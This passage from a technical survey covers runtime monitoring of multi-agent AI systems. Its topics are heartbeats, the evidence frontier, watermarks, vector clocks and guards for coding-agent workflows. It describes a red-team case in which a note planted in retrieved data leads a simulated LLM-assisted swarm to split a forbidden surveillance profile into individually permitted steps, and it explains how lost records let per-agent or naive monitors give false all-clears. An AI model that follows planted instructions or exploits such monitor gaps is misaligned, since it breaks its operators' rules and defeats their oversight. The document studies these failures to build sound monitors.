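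Kekatos and colleagues prove that if an agent's harness sends nothing for a period, no sound monitor can conclude that a rule was kept in that period if the agent could have helped to break it. Some regular message is therefore necessary, but one heartbeat per agent per period is enough to account for the records, however many there are.

### Noticing that an agent has gone silent

Heartbeats can also go missing, so the monitor needs a timeout. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, the monitor marks the agent as silent.

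The timer has to run on the monitor's own clock. Some monitors advance their clock only when a new record arrives, so if every agent goes silent, the clock stops and the timeout never fires. Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure*, using a monitor that read a shared log file about networked devices. When all the devices went silent, the monitor's rule for detecting silent devices never fired. With a separate clock that ticked once a second, the rule fired within one tick of its five-second deadline.

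A timeout is reliable only if message delay has a known limit. Suppose the Reviewer's harness sends a heartbeat every five seconds and messages take at most two seconds. One heartbeat might arrive immediately and the next might take the full two seconds, so up to seven seconds can pass between arrivals when nothing is wrong. A longer silence means that the harness did not send a heartbeat on time or that the network did not deliver it within the limit.

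In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of different timeouts in 300 simulated missions of the robot swarm mentioned earlier. Communications in these missions sometimes stalled for a long time.

| Timeout | False reports of silence per mission | Time to detect a jammed vehicle |
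|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | about 2.9 | not given |
| 5 seconds | about 0.5 | about 4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0 | about 9 seconds |

They considered five seconds the best compromise. A false report of silence only turns some verdicts into "unknown", so it does not make the monitor unsound.

### The evidence frontier

Even with a timeout, if the network cuts off the Reviewer, the monitor may detect neither a gap nor an overdue heartbeat for several seconds. During that time, a verdict of "no violation as of now" could be false.

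Kekatos and colleagues avoid this by changing the time to which the verdict refers. The *evidence frontier* is the latest time up to which the monitor can show that it holds every relevant record. To find it at time *t*, the monitor takes each relevant agent's latest heartbeat for which it holds all the records counted. If *u*ₐ(*t*) is the time at which agent *a*'s harness sent that heartbeat, the frontier is the earliest of these times:

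F(*t*) = min over all relevant agents *a* of *u*ₐ(*t*).

A verdict of "no violation" then covers events up to F(*t*) and makes no claim about later ones.

Suppose the Reviewer approves change 92 at 10:19:50 and revokes the approval at 10:20:01, and the Deployer deploys the change at 10:20:03. The two clocks agree and the Deployer's record arrives promptly, but the network loses the revocation record, which is number 14.

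| Arrival | Message from the Reviewer's harness | Reviewer's records complete up to | Verdict on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20:01 | Heartbeat sent at 10:20:00, highest number 13 | 10:20:00 | not yet deployed |
| 10:20:07 | Heartbeat sent at 10:20:05, highest number 14 | 10:20:00 | unknown |
| 10:20:09 | Second copy of record 14 | 10:20:05 | violation |

Without the revocation, the second heartbeat would have contained the number 13, and the monitor could have cleared the deployment at 10:20:07. The monitor needs complete records only from the Reviewer to judge this one deployment, but it also needs complete records from the Deployer to clear the whole morning.

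The frontier always lags behind the present. Let *P* be the time between heartbeats and *D* the maximum delay of any message. A heartbeat sent at 10:20:00 arrives by 10:20:02, and so do all the records it counts, because the harness sent them earlier. The next heartbeat leaves at 10:20:05 and may not arrive until 10:20:07. Just before then, the frontier may still be at 10:20:00. If the network loses nothing, the lag is therefore at most

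*P* + *D* = 5 + 2 = 7 seconds.

If every message takes the full two seconds, the lag rises from two seconds to seven, then drops back to two when the next heartbeat arrives, so it averages 4.5 seconds. The seven-second limit also holds for several agents, because it holds for each of them.

*D* has to include any time a record spends in a buffer. If the harness holds records for up to five seconds before sending them, *D* is seven seconds and the lag can reach 12 seconds.

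The frontier remains sound even if message delay has no limit, because a late record or heartbeat only delays its advance. A delay limit is needed only to bound how far the frontier can lag. If the Reviewer stays cut off, the frontier stops advancing. The last verdict remains true for the period it covers, but the end of that period recedes further into the past. After the timeout, the monitor returns "unknown" for the present.

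A violation that no missing record could excuse, such as the deletion of a production database, does not have to wait for the frontier.

### Watermarks in stream processing

Software that processes continuous streams of data has a similar problem. Before it announces the winner of an online auction, for example, it has to decide whether all the bids have arrived. Many systems use a *watermark* for this. *One SQL to Rule Them All* (Begoli, Hyde and colleagues, 2019) defines a watermark as a function from the time at which the system processes data to the time at which events occurred. A watermark of 10:20:00 when the system's clock reads 10:20:07 is an assertion that every record still to come will have a timestamp after 10:20:00.

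The evidence frontier is the same kind of assertion, so it is a watermark in this sense. But Begoli and colleagues allow systems to set watermarks "deterministically or heuristically", and many systems use heuristics. *Aion* (2020) explains that it is generally impossible to tell when all the events in a time window have arrived. *Open Data Fabric* (2021) defines a watermark as a statement that the system has, with high probability, observed all events before a certain time.

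A simple heuristic sets the watermark by subtracting a fixed allowance from the latest timestamp received. With an allowance of two minutes, a record stamped 10:22 moves the watermark to 10:20. The watermark passes 10:19 even if the record of a 10:19 revocation is lost or an hour late. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the example of a user who disconnects from the internet, whose logs may arrive after the watermark has passed their timestamps. According to *Real-time Event Joining in Practice With Kafka and Flink* (2024), watermarks help only with slightly late events, and waiting longer makes results more accurate but slower.

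This is usually acceptable for a count of website visits, since a few late records barely change the total and the system can correct it later. But if a late record contradicted a monitor's decision to clear a deployment, the monitor would have to withdraw a definite verdict that somebody may already have acted on.

Some stream processors track progress more strictly. *Timestamp tokens* (2022) describes Naiad, which notifies a program that a given time is complete only after delivering all messages for that time. Naiad introduced a model called Timely Dataflow, in which, according to *Shared Arrangements* (2018), machines exchange progress updates and use them to calculate frontiers. But these guarantees cover only messages inside the system, so Naiad cannot detect that the network lost a record on the way from the Reviewer's harness. The harness would still have to number its records and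 send heartbeats.

### The robot swarm experiment

Kekatos and colleagues tested these mechanisms on the swarm described earlier, of three aerial vehicles and one ground vehicle on a simulated surveillance mission. The vehicles are ordered not to compile a complete profile of a protected site without approval. An attacker plants a note in the data they retrieve, with instructions to divide the work. One vehicle collects coordinates, another takes images, a third identifies communications equipment, and the fourth maps access routes.

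Each of these actions is permitted on its own. Together, the vehicles compile the forbidden profile and exceed the swarm's limit on radio emissions. One of them also enters a restricted zone without authorisation. These three violations, under each of the three fault conditions, make up the nine incidents:

| Monitor | No fault | One record dropped | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
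| Separate checks on each vehicle | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 9 |
| Central monitor with ordinary delivery | 3 of 3 detected | 2 of 3 detected | 1 of 3 detected | 3 |
| Central monitor with the full protocol | 3 of 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

The figure of nine for the separate checks depends partly on how the researchers count. These checks cannot express a rule about the whole swarm, so the researchers treat the mission as cleared whenever all four vehicles pass their own checks.

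In the comparison between the two central monitors, the protocol changed the three false all-clears to "unknown". It detected no additional violations, because detecting them required the missing records.

The researchers then removed one mechanism at a time and found that neither could replace the other. Without the check for missing numbers, the protocol gave one false all-clear when a record was dropped and none when a vehicle was jammed. Without the monitor's own clock, it gave no false all-clears for the dropped record and two for the jammed vehicle. The jamming hid both part of the forbidden profile and some of the radio emissions.

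In the experiment with networked devices, Kekatos and colleagues injected faults into a run with seven violations. The shared-log monitor missed six and reported them as clean, while the full system detected all seven. Removing the clock made the system wrongly report "clean" twice. Removing guaranteed delivery, correct ordering or overflow protection each made it miss one violation, but it answered "unknown" because it could still detect the fault.

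These results mainly confirm that the software works as designed, since the researchers chose faults that the mechanisms are meant to detect. A deterministic simulator generated the mission in the swarm's fault tests, and real language models produced the divided attack in separate tests. Kekatos and colleagues also ran 500 missions with random timing and random participants. When a randomly chosen relevant record went missing, the ordinary central monitor wrongly cleared every mission and the protocol cleared none.

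The experiments got their correct answers by running essentially the same rule code on the records before transmission, so they test whether the evidence arrives but would not expose a badly written rule.

### What the heartbeats cost

Kekatos and colleagues later used the swarm's monitoring code to study bandwidth, changes in membership and the destruction of a collector. These three experiments simulated the network and its timing. The simulated vehicles reported honestly and their timestamps never went backwards, as the theory assumes. Time advanced in steps called ticks, and the monitor gave a verdict at each tick.

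In the bandwidth experiment, each vehicle produced four records per reporting period, and a heartbeat took up 24 bytes. The results combine a run without faults, a run with a dropped record and a run with a jammed vehicle:

| What each vehicle sends | Bytes per period | False all-clears | Unknown verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records and heartbeats | 364 | 0 of 69 ticks | 26 of 69 ticks |
| Half the records and heartbeats | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
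| A quarter of the records and heartbeats | 108 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Heartbeats only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All records, no heartbeats | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the heartbeats saved 24 of 364 bytes, or less than 7 percent, but caused 25 false all-clears in 72 ticks. The dropped record was the last one from its vehicle, so the monitor could not detect the gap from a later record. Because the monitor expected no heartbeats from the jammed vehicle, it could not treat their absence as a sign of missing records.

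When records were left out instead, the monitor never gave a false all-clear, but it never detected the violation either. A team that has to save bandwidth can therefore keep its monitor sound by dropping records and keeping the heartbeats, although the monitor may no longer detect violations of the rules that depend on the missing records.

A heartbeat stays the same size however busy the agent is. As the number of records per period rose from one to 16, the heartbeat's share of the traffic fell from 19 percent to under 2 percent. The share would be even smaller for AI agents whose records contain long prompts.

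The protocol also adds little delay. In tests with real message brokers (programs that pass messages between senders and receivers), a verdict took a median of 3.7 milliseconds. When the link dropped 10 percent of messages and the software had to resend them, the median was 42 milliseconds, and no accepted record was lost.

### Agents that join and leave

The frontier is the earliest time among all relevant agents, so the monitor needs a complete list of them. Suppose the team starts a second Deployer at 11:00 without adding it to the list. At noon, the monitor has complete records from the Reviewer and the first Deployer, so it reports no violations for the morning. That report is wrong if the second Deployer deployed an unapproved change before noon.

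Numbering alone doesn't reveal missing records from an agent that is unknown to the monitor. Basin and colleagues suggest that a new component send a registration request and wait for confirmation before it becomes active. For AI agents, the harness could enforce this by blocking tool calls until the monitor confirms the registration. Registration matters most when an orchestrator creates agents during a task.

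Departures cause a different problem. Suppose an agent called Checker has to test the backups between 11:00 and noon, and the monitor receives nothing from it after 10:50. There are two possible explanations:

- The team shut Checker down at 10:50 and nobody took over, so the rule was broken.
- The network cut Checker off at 10:50, but it tested the backups at 11:30, so the rule was obeyed.

The monitor has the same evidence in both cases and must answer "unknown". Kekatos and colleagues prove that a perfect detector of which agents are reachable would not help, since Checker is unreachable either way. To give any other answer, the monitor needs a numbered record of the departure, delivered as reliably as any other record. If that record is number 58 and the monitor has the previous 57, none of which records a test, it can report a violation.

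The researchers tested this with the swarm's rule that vehicles must keep four sectors under observation. In three of the six missions, a vehicle left and no other vehicle covered its sector. In the other three, the vehicle kept observing but the monitor could not receive data from it.

| How the monitor treats a silent vehicle | False all-clears | Unknown when the departure had settled the question | Correct decisions |
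|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that it has left | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes that it is still a member | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Relies on numbered join and leave records | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The figures are counts of ticks rather than missions. The first policy gave a false all-clear at every scored tick of every mission with a departure. With join and leave records, the monitor still returned "unknown" when a vehicle had really been cut off. The monitor can settle those verdicts only if the vehicle sends its backlog when it reconnects.

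### When a collector is destroyed

Records usually pass through a collector on their way to the monitor. If the collector numbers them, the monitor can miss the loss of some records. Suppose the collector receives four records from the Reviewer, numbers them 1 to 4, forwards the first two, and then suffers a disk failure that destroys the rest. A replacement collector starts its own sequence. The monitor then has an unbroken sequence from each collector and no sign that the two lost records existed.

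If the Reviewer's harness had numbered the records 21 to 24, the monitor would detect that 23 and 24 were missing once it received record 25 or a heartbeat. Until one of these arrived, a verdict about the present could still be false. The evidence frontier prevents this because it does not move past the Reviewer's last complete heartbeat.

A monitor that detects lost records still needs a way to recover them. If the harness deletes a record as soon as the collector confirms receipt, the collector may hold the only copy. The harness therefore has to keep each record until either the monitor or a store that would survive the loss of the collector confirms receipt.

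Kekatos and colleagues destroyed a collector at six different times during the simulated mission and compared these choices:

| Who numbers records | Verdict covers time up to | Vehicle keeps records until confirmation by | Runs with a false all-clear | Length of false all-clear | Runs eventually resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Present | Collector | 6 of 6 | 22 ticks | 0 of 6 |
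| Collector | Present | Monitor | 6 of 6 | 7 ticks | 6 of 6 |
| Vehicle | Present | Collector | 6 of 6 | 7 ticks | 0 of 6 |
| Vehicle | Present | Monitor | 6 of 6 | 7 ticks | 6 of 6 |
| Vehicle | Frontier | Collector | 0 of 6 | 0 ticks | 0 of 6 |
| Vehicle | Frontier | Monitor | 0 of 6 | 0 ticks | 6 of 6 |

With collector numbering and no surviving copies, the false all-clear lasted for the rest of the mission. Numbering by the vehicles shortened it to seven ticks, the time until the affected vehicle's next message. The experiment showed that this numbering was not enough, contrary to what the researchers had originally thought. Only the frontier removed the false all-clears, but it introduced an average lag of 4.3 ticks.

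They repeated three of the configurations with real message brokers, killing the collector's process and deleting its unsent records. The frontier again prevented every false all-clear. The other configurations gave a false all-clear in four to six of the six runs, depending on when messages happened to arrive.

A replacement collector has no record of what its predecessor received, so under the protocol it marks a gap from the last position the monitor confirmed to the moment the replacement took over. Verdicts that depend on this period stay unknown until the vehicles resend their records.

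Keeping records until the monitor confirms them requires storage, which may fill up. Kekatos and colleagues sent 2,000 messages to a store with room for 1,000 while nothing was reading from it. The store lost 1,000 messages without reporting an error when it was set to discard the oldest ones. When they set it to refuse new messages instead, it returned 1,000 errors, which identified the messages the sender still had to keep. At 1,930 messages per second, the rate of their test with 1,000 simulated devices, a store with room for a million messages would fill after about 8.6 minutes of an outage.

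The record also has to reach permanent storage before a crash. In a test that crashed the forwarding program while it handled the 25th of 50 messages, the program lost that message if it had not yet written it to disk, and otherwise lost nothing. After one of these crashes, it sent a message twice, and the receiver used the message's identifier to discard the copy.

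## Ordering events by cause when agents share no clock

Suppose the monitor holds every record from the Reviewer and the Deployer. The Reviewer approved change 93 and later revoked the approval, and the Deployer deployed the change. Record numbers give the order of each agent's own events, but they don't show whether the Reviewer's record 14 came before the Deployer's record 8. Timestamps can show this order only if the two clocks agree closely enough, which the next section covers. Without clocks, the monitor can use messages between agents to order some events, because no agent can receive a message before another agent sends it.

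### Happens-before

Lamport (1978), in *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system*, built an order of events on this fact. Event *e* *happens before* event *f*, or *e* → *f*, if

- one agent performs both events, and *e* comes first;
- *e* sends a message and *f* receives it; or
- a chain of such steps leads from *e* to *f*.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happens before the other. Concurrent events can occur an hour apart, as long as no chain of messages establishes which came first. In a later note on the paper, Lamport compares this to special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have caused the other.

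Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993), in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, caution that *e* → *f* means only that *e* may have influenced *f*. For example, the Deployer can receive a message and ignore it.

### Vector clocks

To compare events without tracing every chain, each harness can attach a *vector clock* to its records. This is a list of counts, one for each agent. It works as follows:

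1. Every count starts at zero.
2. When an agent acts or sends a message, its harness adds one to the agent's own count.
3. Every message carries the sender's vector.
4. When an agent receives a message, its harness takes the larger of the two counts in each position, then adds one to the agent's own count.

In the example of change 93, a third agent, the Tester, reports to the Reviewer. Each vector lists the counts for the Tester, the Reviewer and the Deployer, in that order.

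| Event | Calculation | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Tester sends a passing result to the Reviewer | add one | (1, 0, 0) |
| Reviewer receives the result | larger of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), add one | (1, 1, 0) |
| Reviewer sends its approval to the Deployer | add one | (1, 2, 0) |
| Deployer receives the approval | larger of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0), add one | (1, 2, 1) |
| Deployer deploys the change | add one | (1, 2, 2) |
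| Reviewer revokes the approval and notifies the Deployer | add one | (1, 3, 0) |
| Deployer receives the notice | larger of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 0), add one | (1, 3, 3) |

One event happens before another exactly when none of its counts is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. The test result, (1, 0, 0), therefore happens before the deployment, (1, 2, 2), although the Tester never contacted the Deployer. The approval also happens before the deployment. The revocation, (1, 3, 0), has a higher Reviewer count than the deployment but a lower Deployer count, so the two are concurrent and the table could have listed them in either order.

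A single number per event would not show this. Lamport's original logical clock adds one at each event. When a message arrives, the clock is first set to the number in the message if that is higher. It would number the revocation 4 and the deployment 5. A monitor that treated these numbers as the order of events would report a violation without evidence for it.

Vectors also help a monitor process records that arrive out of order. In Babaoğlu and Marzullo's rule, the monitor holds back each record until it has processed everything that happens before it. If the deployment record arrives first, its vector shows that the monitor still needs one record from the Tester, two from the Reviewer and an earlier one from the Deployer. The monitor does not wait for the revocation, which is concurrent with the deployment. The rule needs no limit on message delay, but a lost record blocks every record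 that depends on it.

### Consistent cuts

Some rules concern the combined state of several agents, such as a rule that no two agents may hold the production password at once. To check such a rule, the monitor must assemble a combined state from several logs.

A *cut* consists of the first few events of each agent. It is *consistent* if, for every event it contains, it also contains everything that happens before that event. The cut containing only the first event of each agent in the table is inconsistent, because in it the Deployer has received an approval that the Reviewer has not yet sent.

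Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, give a test that uses only vectors. Let *e*ᵢ be the last event of agent *i* in the cut, and V(*e*)[*i*] the count for agent *i* in the vector of event *e*. The cut is consistent if

V(*e*ᵢ)[*i*] ≥ V(*e*ⱼ)[*i*] for all agents *i* and *j*.

In the inconsistent cut, the Deployer's vector counts two events by the Reviewer, but the cut contains only one.

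Babaoğlu and Marzullo show how an inconsistent cut can cause a false violation. A monitor asks three processes which requests they have yet to answer. Every reply is accurate, but the replies describe different moments. One process reports a request that its sender had not yet sent when the sender replied to the monitor. Together, the replies make it look as if each process is waiting for another in a circle, so the monitor reports a deadlock that never existed.

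### Possibly and definitely

A consistent cut is a state the system could have been in, but the real run may have taken another path. Cooper and Marzullo therefore consider every order of events that agrees with happens-before. A condition

- *possibly* held if at least one of these orders passes through a state in which it is true;
- *definitely* held if all of them do.

For change 93, the Tester's and Reviewer's events up to the approval have a fixed order, and the Deployer's receipt of the notice comes last. The three events in between allow three orders:

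| Possible order | Deployment rule |
|---|---|
| Deployer receives approval, deploys; Reviewer revokes | Obeyed |
| Deployer receives approval; Reviewer revokes; Deployer deploys | Broken |
| Reviewer revokes; Deployer receives approval, deploys | Broken |

The run breaks the rule if it passes through a state in which the Reviewer has revoked the approval and the Deployer has not yet deployed. This condition possibly held but did not definitely hold. The three orders need not be equally probable, so the chance of a violation need not be two-thirds.

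A sound monitor can report a violation only if one definitely occurred. With a complete log, it can report "no violation" if none could have occurred. In the remaining cases, including this one, it must report "unknown".

The monitor can sometimes establish that a condition held without determining the order of events. In all three orders, change 93 ends up in production without a valid approval. If the team also had a rule against leaving unapproved changes in production, the monitor could report a violation.

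Cooper and Marzullo were interested in debugging, where possible violations are valuable because a program that could have entered a bad state almost certainly has a bug, even if this run avoided that state. The deployment team could likewise use possible violations to find weak points when testing its agents, but leave those violations out of incident reports that accuse an agent.

A monitor that reports only definite violations will miss some real ones. If the Reviewer revoked the approval before the deployment, but no message connected the two events, the verdict stays "unknown". The team could avoid this by changing the rule so that a revocation takes effect only when the Deployer receives it. The monitor could then decide every case from the order of the Deployer's own events, but the Reviewer could no longer stop a deployment instantly.

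### The number of possible orders

Cooper and Marzullo's algorithm determines whether a condition definitely held by starting from the initial state and adding one event at a time. At each step, it lists the consistent states it can reach without passing through a state where the condition is true. If the list becomes empty, the condition becomes true in every possible order of events, so it definitely held. To determine whether the condition possibly held, the algorithm goes through the consistent states and stops at the first one where the condition is true.

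The monitor's work is proportional to the number of consistent states. With *n* agents and up to *k* events each, this number can grow like *k*ⁿ. If each agent has 100 events, three agents can produce about a million states and ten agents about 10²⁰. Messages between agents rule out some of these states. Cooper and Marzullo reduce the number further by having each process report only events that could change the condition.

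The deployment rule is much easier to check when a single Reviewer issues all approvals, because the monitor needs only one pass through the Reviewer's records. The deployment's vector gives the number of Reviewer events that happened before it. The first Reviewer event whose vector counts the deployment came after it. The deployment could have occurred at any point between these two limits. If the approval was in force throughout that interval, the monitor can clear the deployment, and if it was never in force, the monitor can report a violation. For change 93, the interval begins with the approval and includes the revocation, so the approval was in force for only part of it and the verdict is "unknown".

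*Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* finds that, under reasonable assumptions, algorithms based on real-time clocks require less computation than those based on the happens-before ordering.

### A test failure in transit

The orders so far concern what an outside monitor can establish, but an agent inside the system also has to act on incomplete information. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives the example of a team of coding agents in which a TestRunner tests a proposed code change, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it.

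The TestRunner reports that the required tests have passed. A further test then fails, and the TestRunner sends a second report. While that report is in transit, the Committer receives a proposal to merge the change and has to decide whether to accept it.

Causal Past Logic is a language for writing conditions on such decisions. Bollig calls these conditions *guards*. A guard can refer to another agent's state, but only as far as information about it has reached the agent that decides. The operator @A(φ) evaluates the condition φ at the latest event of agent A that happens before the current one. The expression @A.x reads the variable x at the same event. The part of the Committer's guard that concerns tests is

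@TestRunner.candidate = candidate, and
@TestRunner((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) since status = passed).

The first line checks that the test result is for the version the Committer is about to merge. The second line requires a pass with no later failure or restart. The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" whenever it begins a new version, so a pass for an old version cannot count for a new one. The guard has matching conditions for the Security agent.

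In the example, the latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer comes before the failure, so the guard is true and the Committer may merge. Bollig points out that a monitor using a log sorted by send time would place the failure before the decision and block the merge.

Guards are either true or false, with no value for "unknown". If no information about the TestRunner has reached the Committer, @TestRunner(φ) is false for every φ, so the guard above blocks the merge. The guard "not @TestRunner(status = failed)" would allow the merge because it is true before any test has run, so the programmer should require a pass instead of the absence of a failure.

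### What each agent has to store

Bollig added the logic to ZipperGen, a Python framework in which a programmer describes a whole workflow and the software derives a program for each agent. A monitor runs alongside each agent and keeps

- a vector clock;
- a table with the truth value of every part of every guard at each agent's latest visible event;
- a table of the variables that guards read from other agents.

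Every message carries the sender's vector and both tables. When an agent receives a message, its monitor copies the entries for each agent whose count is higher in the message than in its own vector. It then adds one to its own agent's count, updates that agent's variables and evaluates the guards. A late message cannot overwrite newer entries, because its counts are lower.

The monitor does not need to store past events, because "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A since B" was true at the agent's previous event.

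Suppose the tests pass at the TestRunner's event 2 and it reports the pass at event 3, then the tests fail at event 4 and it reports the failure at event 5. When the Committer decides whether to merge, its vector holds 3 for the TestRunner, and the table entry for the test condition is "true". When the second report arrives, the number rises to 5 and the entry becomes "false", but by then the Committer may have merged the change.

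Bollig proves that, after every event, each monitor computes "true" for a formula exactly when the formula is true at that event under the logic's definition. The proof goes through the events in an order that agrees with happens-before. The main step is the receipt of a message, before which the sender and the receiver may each have information about an initial stretch of a third agent's events. Afterwards, the receiver has the longer stretch, which is why copying the entries with the higher count is enough. The theorem assumes that each message carries the sender's actual monitor state, so a harness that sends a false state could break the guarantee.

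The proof assistant Lean 4 checked the definitions, the update procedure and the theorem. The formal proof does not cover the finite tables, the executable evaluation of truth values or the limits on their size. The proof therefore supports the algorithm, but the Python program could still contain a bug.

The measured costs are small for a team of four agents and rise with the number of agents and conditions:

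| Guard | Agents | Time to process a received message | Data added to each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review example | 4 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 conditions, 4 variables | 2 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 conditions, 4 variables | 32 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 128 conditions, 128 variables | 8 | 2.90 ms | 58.0 KB |

These times leave out encoding and sending the messages, but a few milliseconds matter little when an agent spends seconds generating a response. The added data could matter more in a large group of agents that exchange many short messages.

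Writing the guard correctly is a separate problem. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write two workflows from prose descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results, but in one run the model first put "since" outside the @ operator, which applied the condition to the wrong agent's history. The model's own tests exposed the mistake.

### Breaking a rule and breaking it knowingly

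Suppose the test failed at 10:00:00, the Committer merged the change at 10:00:02, and the report of the failure arrived at 10:00:03. Whether this is a violation depends on which of two rules the team meant:

- **A rule about the outcome:** nobody merges a version after it has failed a test.
- **A rule about conduct:** the Committer does not merge a version after a report of its failure has arrived.

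The outcome rule refers to the true trace, while the conduct rule refers to the Committer's *causal past*, the events that happen before the merge.

| What happened | Outcome rule | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|
| The failure report arrived before the merge | Broken | Broken |
| The test failed before the merge, but the report arrived after it | Broken | Obeyed |
| The test failed after the merge | Obeyed | Obeyed |

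Bollig's example is the second case. Without clocks, an external monitor may be unable to distinguish this case from the third, because the failure and the merge are concurrent in both. The monitor must then return "unknown" for the outcome rule, but it can still determine that the Committer obeyed the conduct rule.

If the outcome rule was broken, the team has to undo the merge, whoever was at fault. If the conduct rule was broken too, the team should look for a fault in the Committer or its harness. If only the outcome rule was broken, it is better to change the workflow, for example by making the Committer wait until the TestRunner has finished its tests. A monitor that relied on send times would wrongly report that the Committer broke the conduct rule, and one that checked only the guard would miss the faulty code in production.

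A broken conduct rule does not quite prove that the agent broke it knowingly, because the harness may have received the failure report without including it in the language model's prompt. The causal past contains everything that could have influenced the decision, so it can show that the report had no recorded route to the Committer. The log would have to include the prompt to show that the model had the report when it decided.

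The causal past can also be too small, because agents may exchange information through channels that the vectors do not cover. Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe a steam pipe that bursts, causing a drop in pressure that a downstream sensor detects. The sensor's message reaches the controller before the message about the burst, and the controller responds to the low pressure by adding heat. When the message about the burst arrives, the heat appears to have burst the pipe. The steam carried the effect of the burst to the downstream sensor, but no message recorded that connection.

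A shared folder can play the same role among AI agents. If the Committer had read about the failure in a shared file, a monitor that tracked only messages would wrongly clear its conduct. The harness can prevent this by treating each write to the file as sending a message and each later read as receiving it.

Information can also go out of date while a single agent is working. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the old date, although no component has failed. In tests with GPT-4o, this error occurred in 1, 35 and 100 percent of sessions for three kinds of task, but Khan had designed the first and last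 kinds to produce extreme results.

An external monitor can detect some violations that no agent could detect from its own causal past. Suppose a deployment and a database migration must never be concurrent. If the two agents never communicate afterwards, directly or through others, no event has both actions in its causal past. Diekert and Muscholl (2012), in *On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems*, use a rule of this form as an example whose violations may not be visible from any single event. A monitor that holds both logs can find that the actions were concurrent by comparing their vector timestamps.

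### What an outside observer can infer about order

Agents that share a database or a set of files may rarely exchange messages. In *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026) studied what an external monitor can infer about the order of operations in such systems. Operations take time, so the monitor tries to infer whether operation A ended before operation B started.

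Vector clocks track the flow of information between operations, so they cannot be used in general to determine whether one operation ended before another started. Operation A may end an hour before operation B starts without passing any information to it, and two overlapping operations may exchange information although neither ended before the other started.

The monitor can instead place marks in a shared log around the start and end of each operation. If A's end mark comes before B's start mark, it reports that A came first. What this report is worth depends on where the marks are:

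| Position of the marks | Reported orders are always real | Every real order is reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start and after the end | Yes | No |
| After the start and before the end | No | Yes |
| Before both, or after both | No | No |

If the start and end marks are placed outside each operation, A ends before its end mark and B starts after its start mark. So if A's end mark comes before B's start mark, A ended before B started. If the marks are placed inside each operation, A may continue after its end mark and B may have started before its start mark, so the monitor can report that A ended before B started when the two overlapped.

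Rodríguez and colleagues prove that no monitor can achieve both guarantees, even if its log puts all the marks in exactly the right order. Suppose the log contains a start mark for a deployment at 10:00:03 and an end mark for a revocation at 10:00:06, both outside their operations. Two different runs could have produced these marks:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation ends | 10:00:04 | 10:00:05 |
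| Deployment starts | 10:00:05 | 10:00:04 |
| Relation | Revocation ended first | Operations overlapped |

The monitor has the same log in both cases, so it gives the same answer. More precise marks would not help, because an operation's actual start and end are not steps in shared memory and always fall between marks.

If a harness writes one log entry before each tool call and another after the response, the operation takes place between the two entries. When these entries go into a common log with a reliable order, and the entry after a revocation precedes the entry before a deployment, the monitor can soundly infer that the revocation ended before the deployment began. If the entries do not establish an order, the monitor has to treat the order as unknown. It could report a false violation if it assumed that an approval came too late because no entries showed it preceding the deployment.

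A shared counter can provide a common order, but it can become a bottleneck. In tests with 64 threads on a 64-core machine, dividing the counter among the threads reduced the average run time from about 700 milliseconds to about 575 while keeping the same ordering guarantee.

Rodríguez and colleagues note that tracing systems such as Google's Dapper, which record where calls between services begin and end, have the same limitation. This explains why some of them report false dependencies between calls and others miss real ones.

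## What bounds on clock error and delay make possible

Timestamps can order events that no message connects, if the machines' clocks agree closely enough. The monitor therefore needs a limit on clock skew.

A limit on how long records take to arrive also limits how long the monitor has to wait for them. If the harness stamps each record when the event occurs, delay has no other effect. But if the monitor has to use arrival times, delay also distorts the times it measures.

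A system can have a limit on clock error without having one on message delay. *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (Danielsson and Sánchez, 2023) studies networks in which clocks stay closely synchronized but messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive.

### Ordering events by timestamp

Suppose any two clocks differ by at most ε at the same moment. If event *e* has timestamp *t* on one machine and event *f* has timestamp *t*′ on another, then

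*e* occurred before *f* if *t*′ − *t* > ε.

When *e* occurred, the other machine's clock showed at most *t* + ε, which is earlier than *t*′, so *f* had not happened yet. If the timestamps are ε or less apart, either event could have come first.

For example, the Reviewer approves change 94 at 10:20:00.000 and the Deployer deploys it at 10:20:00.040, each by its own clock. The monitor has every record from both agents, and there is no revocation.

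| Limit on skew | What the timestamps show | Verdict on the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | The approval came first | No violation |
| 50 ms | Either could have come first | Unknown |

With a limit of 50 ms, the Deployer's clock could be 45 ms ahead of the Reviewer's. The deployment would then have happened 5 ms before the approval.

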